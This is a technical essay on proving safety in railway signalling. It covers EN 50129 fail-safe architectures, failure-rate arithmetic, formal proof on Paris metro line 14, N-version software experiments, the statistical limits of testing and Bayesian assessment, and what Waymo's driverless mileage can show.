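At SIL 3 and 4, signalling equipment must stay safe after any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) allows three ways to achieve this. The new edition (CENELEC, 2026) keeps the annexes on managing faults and on component failures.

In composite fail-safety, two or more channels do the same job, and the train may move only if enough of them agree. A two-out-of-two system stops the train whenever its channels disagree. A two-out-of-three system follows the majority and can keep running after shutting out a faulty channel.

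Reactive fail-safety relies on one channel and an independent checker that acts before a wrong output can do harm. NEN gives the example of a signalling relay that takes more than 100 milliseconds to respond. If the checker finds the fault and cuts the output within that time, the relay does not switch.

Inherent fail-safety depends on the physical properties of a component. A designer may be able to rule out a short circuit in a wire-wound resistor, for instance, if its body has no hollows, its winding has only one layer and its coating is cement or enamel. The designer can then assume a rate of zero for that failure, but must justify the assumption with theory, tests and previous experience.

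### The two-channel formula

Suppose each of two channels fails at a rate of λ per hour, and the system takes a time T to detect a failed channel and force the safe state. The first channel fails λ times an hour on average. Each time, the second has a probability of about λT of failing before the system has dealt with the first. The failures can also come in the opposite order, so

rate of double failures = λ × λT + λ × λT = 2λ²T

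With λ = 10^-5 per hour and T = 1 hour, the two channels have a combined failure rate of 2 × 10^-10 per hour. This is one fifth of the maximum allowed by a 10^-9 target, which neither channel would meet alone.

The formula assumes constant failure rates and a λT much smaller than 1. The system must also detect every fault that would be dangerous in combination with a second one. Without a planned means of detection, NEN sets T equal to the system's lifetime. For a train that runs 6,000 hours a year for 30 years, λT is then 1.8, so the formula no longer applies and the second channel adds little protection.

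Comparing outputs reveals many faults within one computing cycle, but a fault in a rarely used part of memory can remain undetected for months. Designers therefore add periodic tests. If a test runs every hour, it finds a fault after half an hour on average, and the rate of double failures falls to 10^-10.

NEN also reproduces an older German rule that sets the longest permissible detection time for two identical channels at 1/(2,000λ), and describes it as typically more cautious than the formula. For these channels it is less cautious. It allows 50 hours, which would give a double failure rate of 10^-8, while the formula allows only five hours for a target of 10^-9. For that target, the German rule is stricter only if each channel fails less than once in a million hours.

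A two-out-of-three system has three pairs of channels that could fail together and outvote the working one, so the rate of such failures is 6λ²T, or 6 × 10^-10 in the example. Operators accept the higher rate because the trains stop less often. In a fleet running 600,000 train-hours a year, a two-out-of-two system would stop a train about 12 times a year because one channel had failed. A two-out-of-three system would stop one about once in 280 years if staff replace a failed channel within ten hours.

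### When both channels fail together

These results depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose instead that 1% of a channel's failures have a common cause that makes both channels wrong in the same way, so that the comparison finds no difference. Such failures occur at a rate of

0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7 per hour

They outnumber the independent double failures by 500 to 1.

| Time to detect a fault and force the safe state | Independent double failures per hour | Total with 1% common-cause failures |
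|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6 × 10^-14 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^-10 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 5 hours | 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1,000 hours | 2 × 10^-7 | 3.0 × 10^-7 |

Faster detection cannot bring the total below 10^-7, which is a hundred times the target. On average, the example fleet would have 1.8 unsafe failures of this function over 30 years instead of 0.0036. With one-hour detection, the total would stay within 10^-9 only if the common-cause share were below 0.008%, or one failure in 12,500.

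For two computers that compare their results, a common-cause share of 1% is probably too pessimistic. A voltage surge may disturb both computers, but it would rarely corrupt their results in the same way. However, service records can hardly prove a share as low as 0.008%. That would take about 37,500 channel failures with no common-cause failure among them. At 12 channel failures a year, the example fleet would need over 3,000 years to record that many, so engineers have to argue from the design.

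EN 50129 requires a common-cause analysis whenever a calculation multiplies the failure rates of two channels. The analyst looks for physical influences, such as heat or a shared power supply, and functional ones, where faulty data from one channel cause errors in the other. Either kind can start inside or outside the system. NEN recommends reinforced insulation between channels, including between the wires in a cable and the layers of a circuit board. Channels on the same board should have separate power networks, and a monitor should force the safe state before an abnormal supply voltage can cause a hazard. These measures must remain effective for the life of the equipment.

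The supplier must also show how the system detects each fault. For processors, the options include a hardware comparator and software in which two processors check each other's results. For fixed memory, a checksum of at least 16 bits can reveal changed data. The tests must finish within the permitted detection time, and the supplier must show that any fault they miss is harmless, alone or combined with others.

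Equipment cannot test itself while it is switched off. NEN allows a shutdown to last up to 400 times the normal detection time, followed by a full test, and notes that unpowered electronics are about 20 times more reliable. The two figures agree with the formula, because dividing λ by 20 allows T to be 20², or 400, times longer.

### Failure rates for parts

A channel's failure rate λ is calculated from the failure rates of its parts. If 100,000 relays of one type run for a year, they accumulate 876 million operating hours, and nine failures among them would suggest a rate of about 10^-8 per hour. If a channel has 500 parts that each fail at a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour, and the failure of any one part disables the channel, its rate is 10^-5 per hour.

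NEN prefers field data and requires suppliers to identify their sources. The failure rates must reflect the equipment's operating conditions, since a circuit beneath a train may face more heat and vibration than the same circuit in an equipment room. Engineers then examine the ways each part can fail. A resistor can break the circuit, short it or drift in value, and only some of these failures may be dangerous. The supplier has to justify how it divides the part's total failure rate among the different types of failure.

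Integrated circuits are harder to analyse because nobody can list all the ways a complex chip can fail. If a dangerous failure is credible, the analyst has to assume that it accounts for the chip's whole failure rate. This assumption makes the calculation cautious about random failures, but it does not cover a design mistake, which would be present in every channel that uses the chip.

### Software without a failure rate

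The two-channel formula covers only random failures. Each channel's hardware may fail at 10^-5 per hour, but EN 50129 requires the software that both channels share to meet the integrity level of the whole function, here SIL 4.

At SIL 3 and 4, EN 50716 separates the people who write the software from those who check it, so programmers do not test or verify their own components. A verifier checks that each stage correctly follows from the one before, and a validator judges whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use. The project manager must not control the validator's verdict.

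The standard's tables show how strongly each technique is recommended at each level. Those recommended for SIL 3 and 4 include modular design, coding rules, strongly typed languages (which prevent some misuse of data) and formal methods. Suppliers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify what they do instead. Verification includes analysing the code without running it, testing it, measuring how much of it the tests ran and tracing every requirement through the design to a test.

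The supplier also needs evidence for its software tools, especially those that can put a mistake into the running program. A faulty compiler could turn correct source code into a wrong instruction in every channel. The supplier must show that the compiler's output is right or that another check would reveal an error. The main danger with a tool used only for testing is that it misses an existing mistake.

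None of this yields a measured failure rate, because two teams can follow the same tables and leave different mistakes behind. NEN states that quantifying systematic failures is not feasible. It lets a supplier leave these failures out of the TFFR calculation once the supplier has applied the measures for the required SIL.

Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), guidance for the rail industry, explains that a SIL reflects engineering effort, not the safety performance achieved. A system developed to SIL 2 may perform at the level expected of SIL 4, and a system developed to SIL 4 may perform only at the level expected of SIL 2. The guidance therefore advises against calling a product "SIL 4". Suppliers should instead state which functions they designed to meet SIL 4 requirements, and that meeting those requirements depends on correct installation,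 operation and maintenance.

### Formal proof on Paris line 14

Mathematical proof can support a stronger claim about software than testing can, because it covers every case within its assumptions. Its best-known railway use is on Paris metro line 14, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport International, the supplier, used the B method to develop the safety software.

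In B, engineers first write an abstract model with variables, operations and an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. For an anti-collision function, the invariant might be that the software never marks a section of track as free while a train could be in it. They then add detail in steps, called refinements, until they have a version simple enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code.

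At each step, the tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that someone must prove. As *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes, these include the claims that the program's starting state satisfies the invariant and that every operation preserves it. Engineers must also prove that each refinement conforms to the model before it. If they prove all the obligations, the most detailed model cannot violate the invariant, whatever sequence of inputs it receives.

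*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that Line 14 needed 27,800 such proofs for about 115,000 lines of B. According to a post on the System Safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, people had to guide 8.1% of the proofs, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months. The result was 86,000 lines of Ada code. Matra stopped testing the software's units separately or in combination and tested only complete functions.

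*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) states that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, in testing or in more than 20 years of service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) also credits the method with the line's continuing safety, but CLEARSY distributes the proof tool and so has an interest in the claim.

In addition to the proof, engineers at the Paris transport authority, RATP, built their own models of the safety functions with a different method and ran more than 5,000 tests in a simulated environment. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

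The 110 anomalies may be consistent with the claim that nobody found a bug after the proof. RATP worked in parallel with the development, so its engineers may have found the anomalies before Matra completed the proofs. Some may also have been in specifications or data rather than in proved code. Boulanger and Gallardo do not give enough detail to tell. But the 400 criticisms concern the specifications, which a proof in B assumes are correct.

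Matra kept the code separate from the description of the track, and its proof of the code also assumed that the track data had certain properties. A proof that trains keep their distance is of little use if the data put a set of points in the wrong place. RATP checked the data by running the generation process backwards and comparing the result with the original, and found a great many errors.

The proof also depended on the translator and compiler preserving the meaning of the model, the processors executing the code correctly, and the sensors and brakes behaving as modeled. Designers can protect against some of these failures with redundant hardware and checks on the tools. The proof covered only safety-critical properties, not others such as punctuality.

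The method has since spread well beyond Paris. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that about 100 metro lines use an Alstom train control product with code derived from B. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a controller with 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations, so size is no longer the main obstacle. B suits train protection because engineers can state the rules of train protection exactly.

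### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Diversity is another defence against software mistakes. If separate teams write two programs from the same specification, a comparator can stop the train when the results differ. Swedish State Railways used this arrangement in the Gothenburg area, where signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, as if they were hardware channels, can be misleading.

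Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases in 1984 and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

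Six of the programs never failed, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred in only about 126 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

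In one pair of programs, the Virginia program failed on 323 cases and the California program failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

Some mistakes came from common misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Roughly half of the faults found affected two or more programs. Isolating the programmers carefully would not have prevented this, because the difficulty lay in the problem itself.

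Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed proper development methods. They considered the testing inadequate and the problem, which had a six-page specification, too small. Their own later experiment used a 64-page specification and six programming languages, and they reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

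Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed. The 200 cases were an entry check on programs that the students had already tested. They also argued that the longer specification had prescribed algorithms and so left less room for diversity. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults, but safety depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The critics had not tested for independence.

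This last answer is convincing, but it does not show that better methods make no difference. Knight and Leveson themselves pointed out that nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods. The strongest support for their result came from a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the report on that experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

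The critics argued that if two programs fail in different ways, the comparator detects the disagreement, so the system does not act on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. The critics' objection matters more for trains than for missiles, because on a railway no answer usually means a safe stop. But when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the program's 241 outputs, the results did not change. Each output is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same output necessarily agree.

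### How much credit diversity deserves

Diversity still made failure less likely. In the first experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure probability from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to roughly 0.000001. The NASA-led experiment showed a similar drop, from 0.006 to 0.0002. An assessor can therefore give credit for diversity without accepting the product of two programs' failure probabilities as the system's. These were small student programs, so a railway supplier cannot assume the same 18-fold improvement.

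Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that well-separated hardware fails independently, but not that programs do, and argue that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. EN 50129 does let a supplier split a function into two independent functions at lower safety integrity levels (SILs), but the risk analysis, requirements, integration and validation must stay at the original level because a mistake there could affect both.

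Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions written from the same specification. This makes it easier to measure how often the versions fail together, but an error in the specification still affects all of them.

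Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, propose combining two different kinds of evidence. One channel has all the functions and a measured failure rate. The other contains only the critical functions and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Under their model, the rate at which both fail is at most

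failure rate of the full channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

If the full channel fails at 10^-5 per hour and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the combined failure rate is 10^-7 per hour. These figures can be multiplied without assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, because a perfect channel never fails. Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to missed deadlines, where analysis of a simple program can support a claim that it is perfect.

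However, the probability of imperfection is a judgement, and an assessor's doubts about the two channels may be linked if both are based on the same requirements. To reach 10^-9 in this example, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the simple channel is perfect. On line 14, the assessor would have had to be equally sure of the specification, the track data and the compiler.

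## What testing and operating hours can prove

An assessor who cannot be 99.99% sure that a program is perfect might instead try to measure its failure rate by running the equipment for a long time and counting the unsafe failures. If a function fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A long failure-free run is evidence against a high rate, because a function with a high rate would probably have failed.

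### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a supplier claims that a function fails at most λ times an hour, and the assessor wants a test that any worse function would pass at most 5% of the time. The exposure follows from

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the exposure rises to 4.6 ÷ λ. The table assumes that each train runs 6,000 hours a year.

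| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 trains | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 3×10^5 | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10^-6 | 3×10^6 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10^-7 | 3×10^7 | 50 years | 5 years |
| 10^-8 | 3×10^8 | 500 years | 50 years |
| 10^-9 | 3×10^9 | 5,000 years | 500 years |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true. An assessor who had good reason to distrust the design before the test may still doubt it after a pass. Good equipment can also fail the test. A function ten times better than the claim has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test, and a function must be 58 times better to have a 95% chance of passing.

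A test can allow for failures if it runs longer. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is 4.74. For a claim of 10^-9, the 1,000 trains would need 790 years with one failure and 1,050 with two. The assessor has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If a supplier plans a failure-free test and extends it only after a failure, a function whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

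### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this limit. They considered an aircraft system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and they write that the cost of such systems rarely allows a test of more than ten.

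Even with a reliability-growth model, testing for very low failure rates can take impractically long. Engineers using such a model record how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extend it. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

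Frequent faults usually appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less risk. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimate less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. In IBM's records of faults in large systems, about a third were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running. Even one such fault causes 2.3×10^-8 failures per hour, 23 times a target of 10^-9.

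Testing redundant channels separately does not help either, unless they fail independently. If two channels each fail at 10^-5 per hour, testing can measure their individual rates quickly, but measuring how often they fail together takes much longer. Butler and Finelli describe channels that fail together at 10^-7 per hour. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an assessor who took that as proof of independence would claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

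Functions that act rarely are easier to test, because testers can skip the time between demands. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure at the aircraft limit falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They consider this result of little importance, because flight controls process ten inputs a second or more. But an obstacle detector on a train may meet a large object only once in 1,000 hours. A rate of 10^-9 per hour then corresponds to one miss in a million encounters, and supporting that rate takes 3 million encounters without a miss. If a simulator runs each encounter in ten seconds, 100 computers can run them all in three and a half days. The remaining difficulty is making the simulated encounters match those on the railway.

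A few functions are simple enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. Software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2^27 possible inputs, about 134 million, so 32 cores could try them all in under four hours. Testing every input makes statistical inference unnecessary, provided that the output depends only on the current input and that testers can recognise a wrong answer. A door interlock might be simple enough to test this way, but an image-recognition program has far too many possible inputs.

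### What a failure-free year promises

Operators want to know how long a good record will last. Bayesian statistics can answer this by starting from a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the results. Suppose the assessor begins with no preference among rates. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

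After a failure-free run of any length, the chance of another failure-free run of the same length is only 50%. Littlewood credits this result to a 1993 paper he wrote with Lorenzo Strigini. If a fleet of 100 trains completes its first year without an unsafe failure, its chance of completing the other 29 years of its service life without one is one in 30. The operator would need 19 years without an unsafe failure to be 95% sure of one more.

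The flat prior is pessimistic for carefully designed and checked equipment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines failure-free running with a probability, based on the assurance work, that the software has no faults. It also argues that certification need not cover an aircraft type's whole life at once. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. But a regulator could start by asking for confidence in only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use that record to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

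This staged approach suits railways, which can open one line or run a few trains before converting a fleet. It exposes fewer passengers to a mistake that the assurance work missed, although the first passengers are still in effect part of a test. The approach also depends heavily on the assurance work. With the flat prior and 95% confidence at each stage, the operator could add only one nineteenth of the hours already run each time, so going from 600,000 hours to 18 million would take 67 stages.

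### When service hours count

EN 50129 treats systematic failures as impossible to quantify. The general standard, IEC 61508, is less restrictive, and its Annex D gives initial guidelines for judging existing software by its operating experience. Because the conditions that trigger a software fault can occur at random, the annex uses the same arithmetic as the zero-failure test. Claiming a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour therefore requires 3×10^7 failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

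Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that developers often just insert their operating hours into the formula. In one typical case, a client has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. That is more than three times the hours needed to claim a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, but the hours support the claim only if the new use meets several conditions.

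The inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as those in the operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its perfect record. Taken literally, this condition would exclude almost every railway record, since no two years bring the same weather and traffic. In practice, an assessor has to argue that none of the differences could trigger a failure, which requires knowing how the software works inside.

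Unnoticed influences on software can also invalidate its operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who told assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of service in places with good reception would not have revealed that dependence.

The record must also include every failure, which is difficult when a failure looks like normal operation. If an automatic monitor brakes a vehicle and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that telling the two apart requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking. They also show that if a log counts failures without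 separating missed dangers from false alarms, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be too optimistic.

Finally, one run must not affect the next. Protection functions that restart from the same state after each demand meet this condition most easily. According to Littlewood, engineers at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, tested the software of the reactor's main protection system with about 46,000 demands after the station was licensed. That many demands without a failure would show, at 99% confidence, that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Before licensing, experts had judged the other evidence sufficient only for one failure in 1,000 demands. For a railway function with one demand every 1,000 hours, one failure in 10,000 demands would equal 10^-7 failures per hour.

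### Adding what the assessor already believes

A zero-failure test of a given length supports the same claim about failure rate whether the function was engineered carefully or hastily. Bayesian methods can take the quality of the engineering into account, but a full prior requires a belief about every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable result.

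Suppose that, after reviewing the design, an assessor is 90% sure that a function fails at most 10^-9 times an hour. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most 10^-7 times. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 10^-9 and the other 10% just above 10^-7, where a bad function is hardest to expose. After T hours without a failure, the confidence is

0.9e^(−10^-9 T) ÷ [0.9e^(−10^-9 T) + 0.1e^(−10^-7 T)]

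It reaches 95% after 7.5 million hours, or 15 months for 1,000 trains. The zero-failure test would take five years.

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 10^-9 | Failure-free hours to be 95% sure of 10^-7 | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5×10^6 | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 3.0×10^7 | 5.0 years |
| 10% | 5.2×10^7 | 8.7 years |

Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for cars. The RAND Corporation had calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as American drivers were in 2013. In Zhao's analysis, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

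A failure adds far more to the required exposure under this method than in the ordinary zero-failure test. Suppose the assessor also accepts that no real function can fail less than 10^-12 times an hour. After one failure, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at that floor, because a function that reliable would almost never have failed. The required exposure rises from 7.5 million hours to about 120 million, or 20 years for the 1,000 trains. In the ordinary test, a failure would multiply the required exposure by only 1.6. The larger increase seems reasonable, because the failure casts doubt on the review that justified the 90%.

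The method cannot make a claim of 10^-9 practical to prove. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of a failure rate of 10^-11 would still need about 750 million failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 trains 126 years. No amount of failure-free running can support a claim stricter than the rate the assessor originally believed.

The 90% figure is the weakest part. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the share of similarly developed and verified systems that were as good as intended. But Littlewood found surprisingly little published evidence linking development methods to reliability in service. A supplier with decades of records on similar interlockings may be able to justify the figure, but the first supplier of a main-line obstacle detector has no such records.

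### Does the simulator contain the rare cases?

Simulation can supply far more exposure than real running. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Railways have a further reason to simulate, because field tests are hard to arrange. *A testing strategy to limit field tests* (Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem for Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme to digitalise the railways. Scheduled trains fill the tracks, few vehicles are available, and adding sensors to a vehicle usually means a new safety assessment and approval.

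One test plan starts with a model of the system, then tests the real software and later the real hardware in a simulated environment. Engineers also replay recorded sensor data and drive a mock-up on an unrestricted test site. Field tests come last. Replayed recordings contain real fog, glare and dirt, but the recorded scene does not change when the software brakes. A simulation can show the effects of braking, but it includes only the conditions its developers have built into it.

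Rare-event sampling makes a simulator more efficient by showing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for it. Suppose a detector misses half of all people in dark clothing in dense fog, and that this combination occurs in one encounter in 100,000. Its overall miss rate is 5×10^-6, so ordinary simulation would show one miss in 200,000 runs. If the engineers instead make the combination appear in half of their runs, 1,000 runs produce about 250 misses. Each miss then counts for only 10^-5 ÷ 0.5, or 2×10^-5, of an ordinary run:

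250 × 2×10^-5 ÷ 1,000 = 5×10^-6

The engineers get the same answer with far less computing. However, to make the correction they must know how often the combination really occurs. If it is ten times more common on a particular line than they assumed, the true miss rate there is about ten times their estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models.

Cases missing from the simulator are a greater problem, because no number of runs will reveal them. The only evidence about them comes from real encounters, where the zero-failure bound applies again. If engineers compare 10,000 real encounters with the simulator and find that it covers them all, they can say with 95% confidence that missing cases make up less than 0.03% of encounters. If the detector failed in every missing case, it could miss up to 3 objects in 10,000, which is 300 times the one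 in a million that a rate of 10^-9 per hour allows. With one encounter per 1,000 hours, collecting the 10,000 would take 1,000 trains about 20 months. Simulation is very good at finding faults and comparing versions, but it cannot by itself support a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour.

### 270 million driverless miles

Driverless taxis provide the largest record for testing these limits. Waymo's safety data cover more than 270 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer).

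These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Given a count of three, the 95% upper limit on the average number of serious crashes Waymo's cars would have over this distance is 7.75, or 13% of the human figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Insurance claims provide an independent check on crash reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*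 (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population.

Deaths are much rarer. The US rate was about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, average American driving would cause between 3.0 and 3.8 deaths over the 271 million miles in Waymo's city totals. Waymo's comparison counts serious and fatal injuries together, so anywhere from none to all three of its serious crashes could have been fatal.

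| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

With no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo's record would show a rate below the 2022 average, but the comparison with the lowest recent average would be borderline. With even one, the mileage would be too short to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below either average. One fatal crash would not suggest that the cars are dangerous, since the rate would be only 0.37 per 100 million miles.

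To show that deaths have fallen by 82%, as much as injury crashes have, Waymo would need to drive 1.24 billion miles without a fatal crash. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach that distance. A fleet whose death rate really was 82% lower would average three deaths over those miles, so Waymo would probably need even longer.

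The national rate is a rough benchmark because it counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes rural roads. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so a fatal-crash rate for those streets would be a fairer comparison.

The best evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths is therefore the drop in serious crashes. The inference is reasonable, because most ways of avoiding a serious crash also avoid a fatal one, but it assumes that a similar share of the remaining crashes is fatal. The mix of crashes has changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. A rare software fault could also kill people without first causing a rise in minor crashes.

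At an assumed average of 15 mph, the road record of 271 million miles is about 18 million hours, the same as the example fleet of 100 trains would run in 30 years. Even with no fatal crashes, that record would support a claimed rate no lower than 1.7×10^-7 per hour. This is above the EU's 10^-7 railway target for critical accidents and far above 10^-9.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the equipment stays the same. But developers of self-driving cars keep updating their software while the miles accumulate, and railways also correct faults and add functions. A change that repairs one fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that this harm cannot be predicted from earlier failures. For safety-critical software, he takes the cautious approach of treating the repaired program as new and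 counting only the hours since the repair.

This rule is very restrictive if updates are frequent. Suppose 1,000 trains receive new software every three months. Each version runs for 1.5 million hours, so even a record with no failures cannot support a claim of fewer than 2×10^-6 failures per hour. Counting all the hours from earlier versions would be just as hard to defend, because a small change in a program can have large effects.

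Zhao and colleagues propose a middle way, in which the assessor estimates how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Under their 90% prior, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support a claim that a car is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that an update made nothing worse, all those miles still count. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million more, far more than the old version needed.

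The last result makes sense even though the assessor could apparently do better by ignoring the old version. Starting again at 69 million miles would require being 90% sure, before any driving, that the new version itself is a hundred times safer than a human driver. In the 80% case, the assessor claims only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. A longer record for the old version can even make the new version harder to prove safe, because the safer the old version appears, the more likely it is that any remaining risk comes from the new version being worse.

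The same question arises when the software stays the same but the conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, when adverse situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A railway that moves a driverless train to a new line could reason the same way only if it has grounds to believe the new line is no more dangerous.

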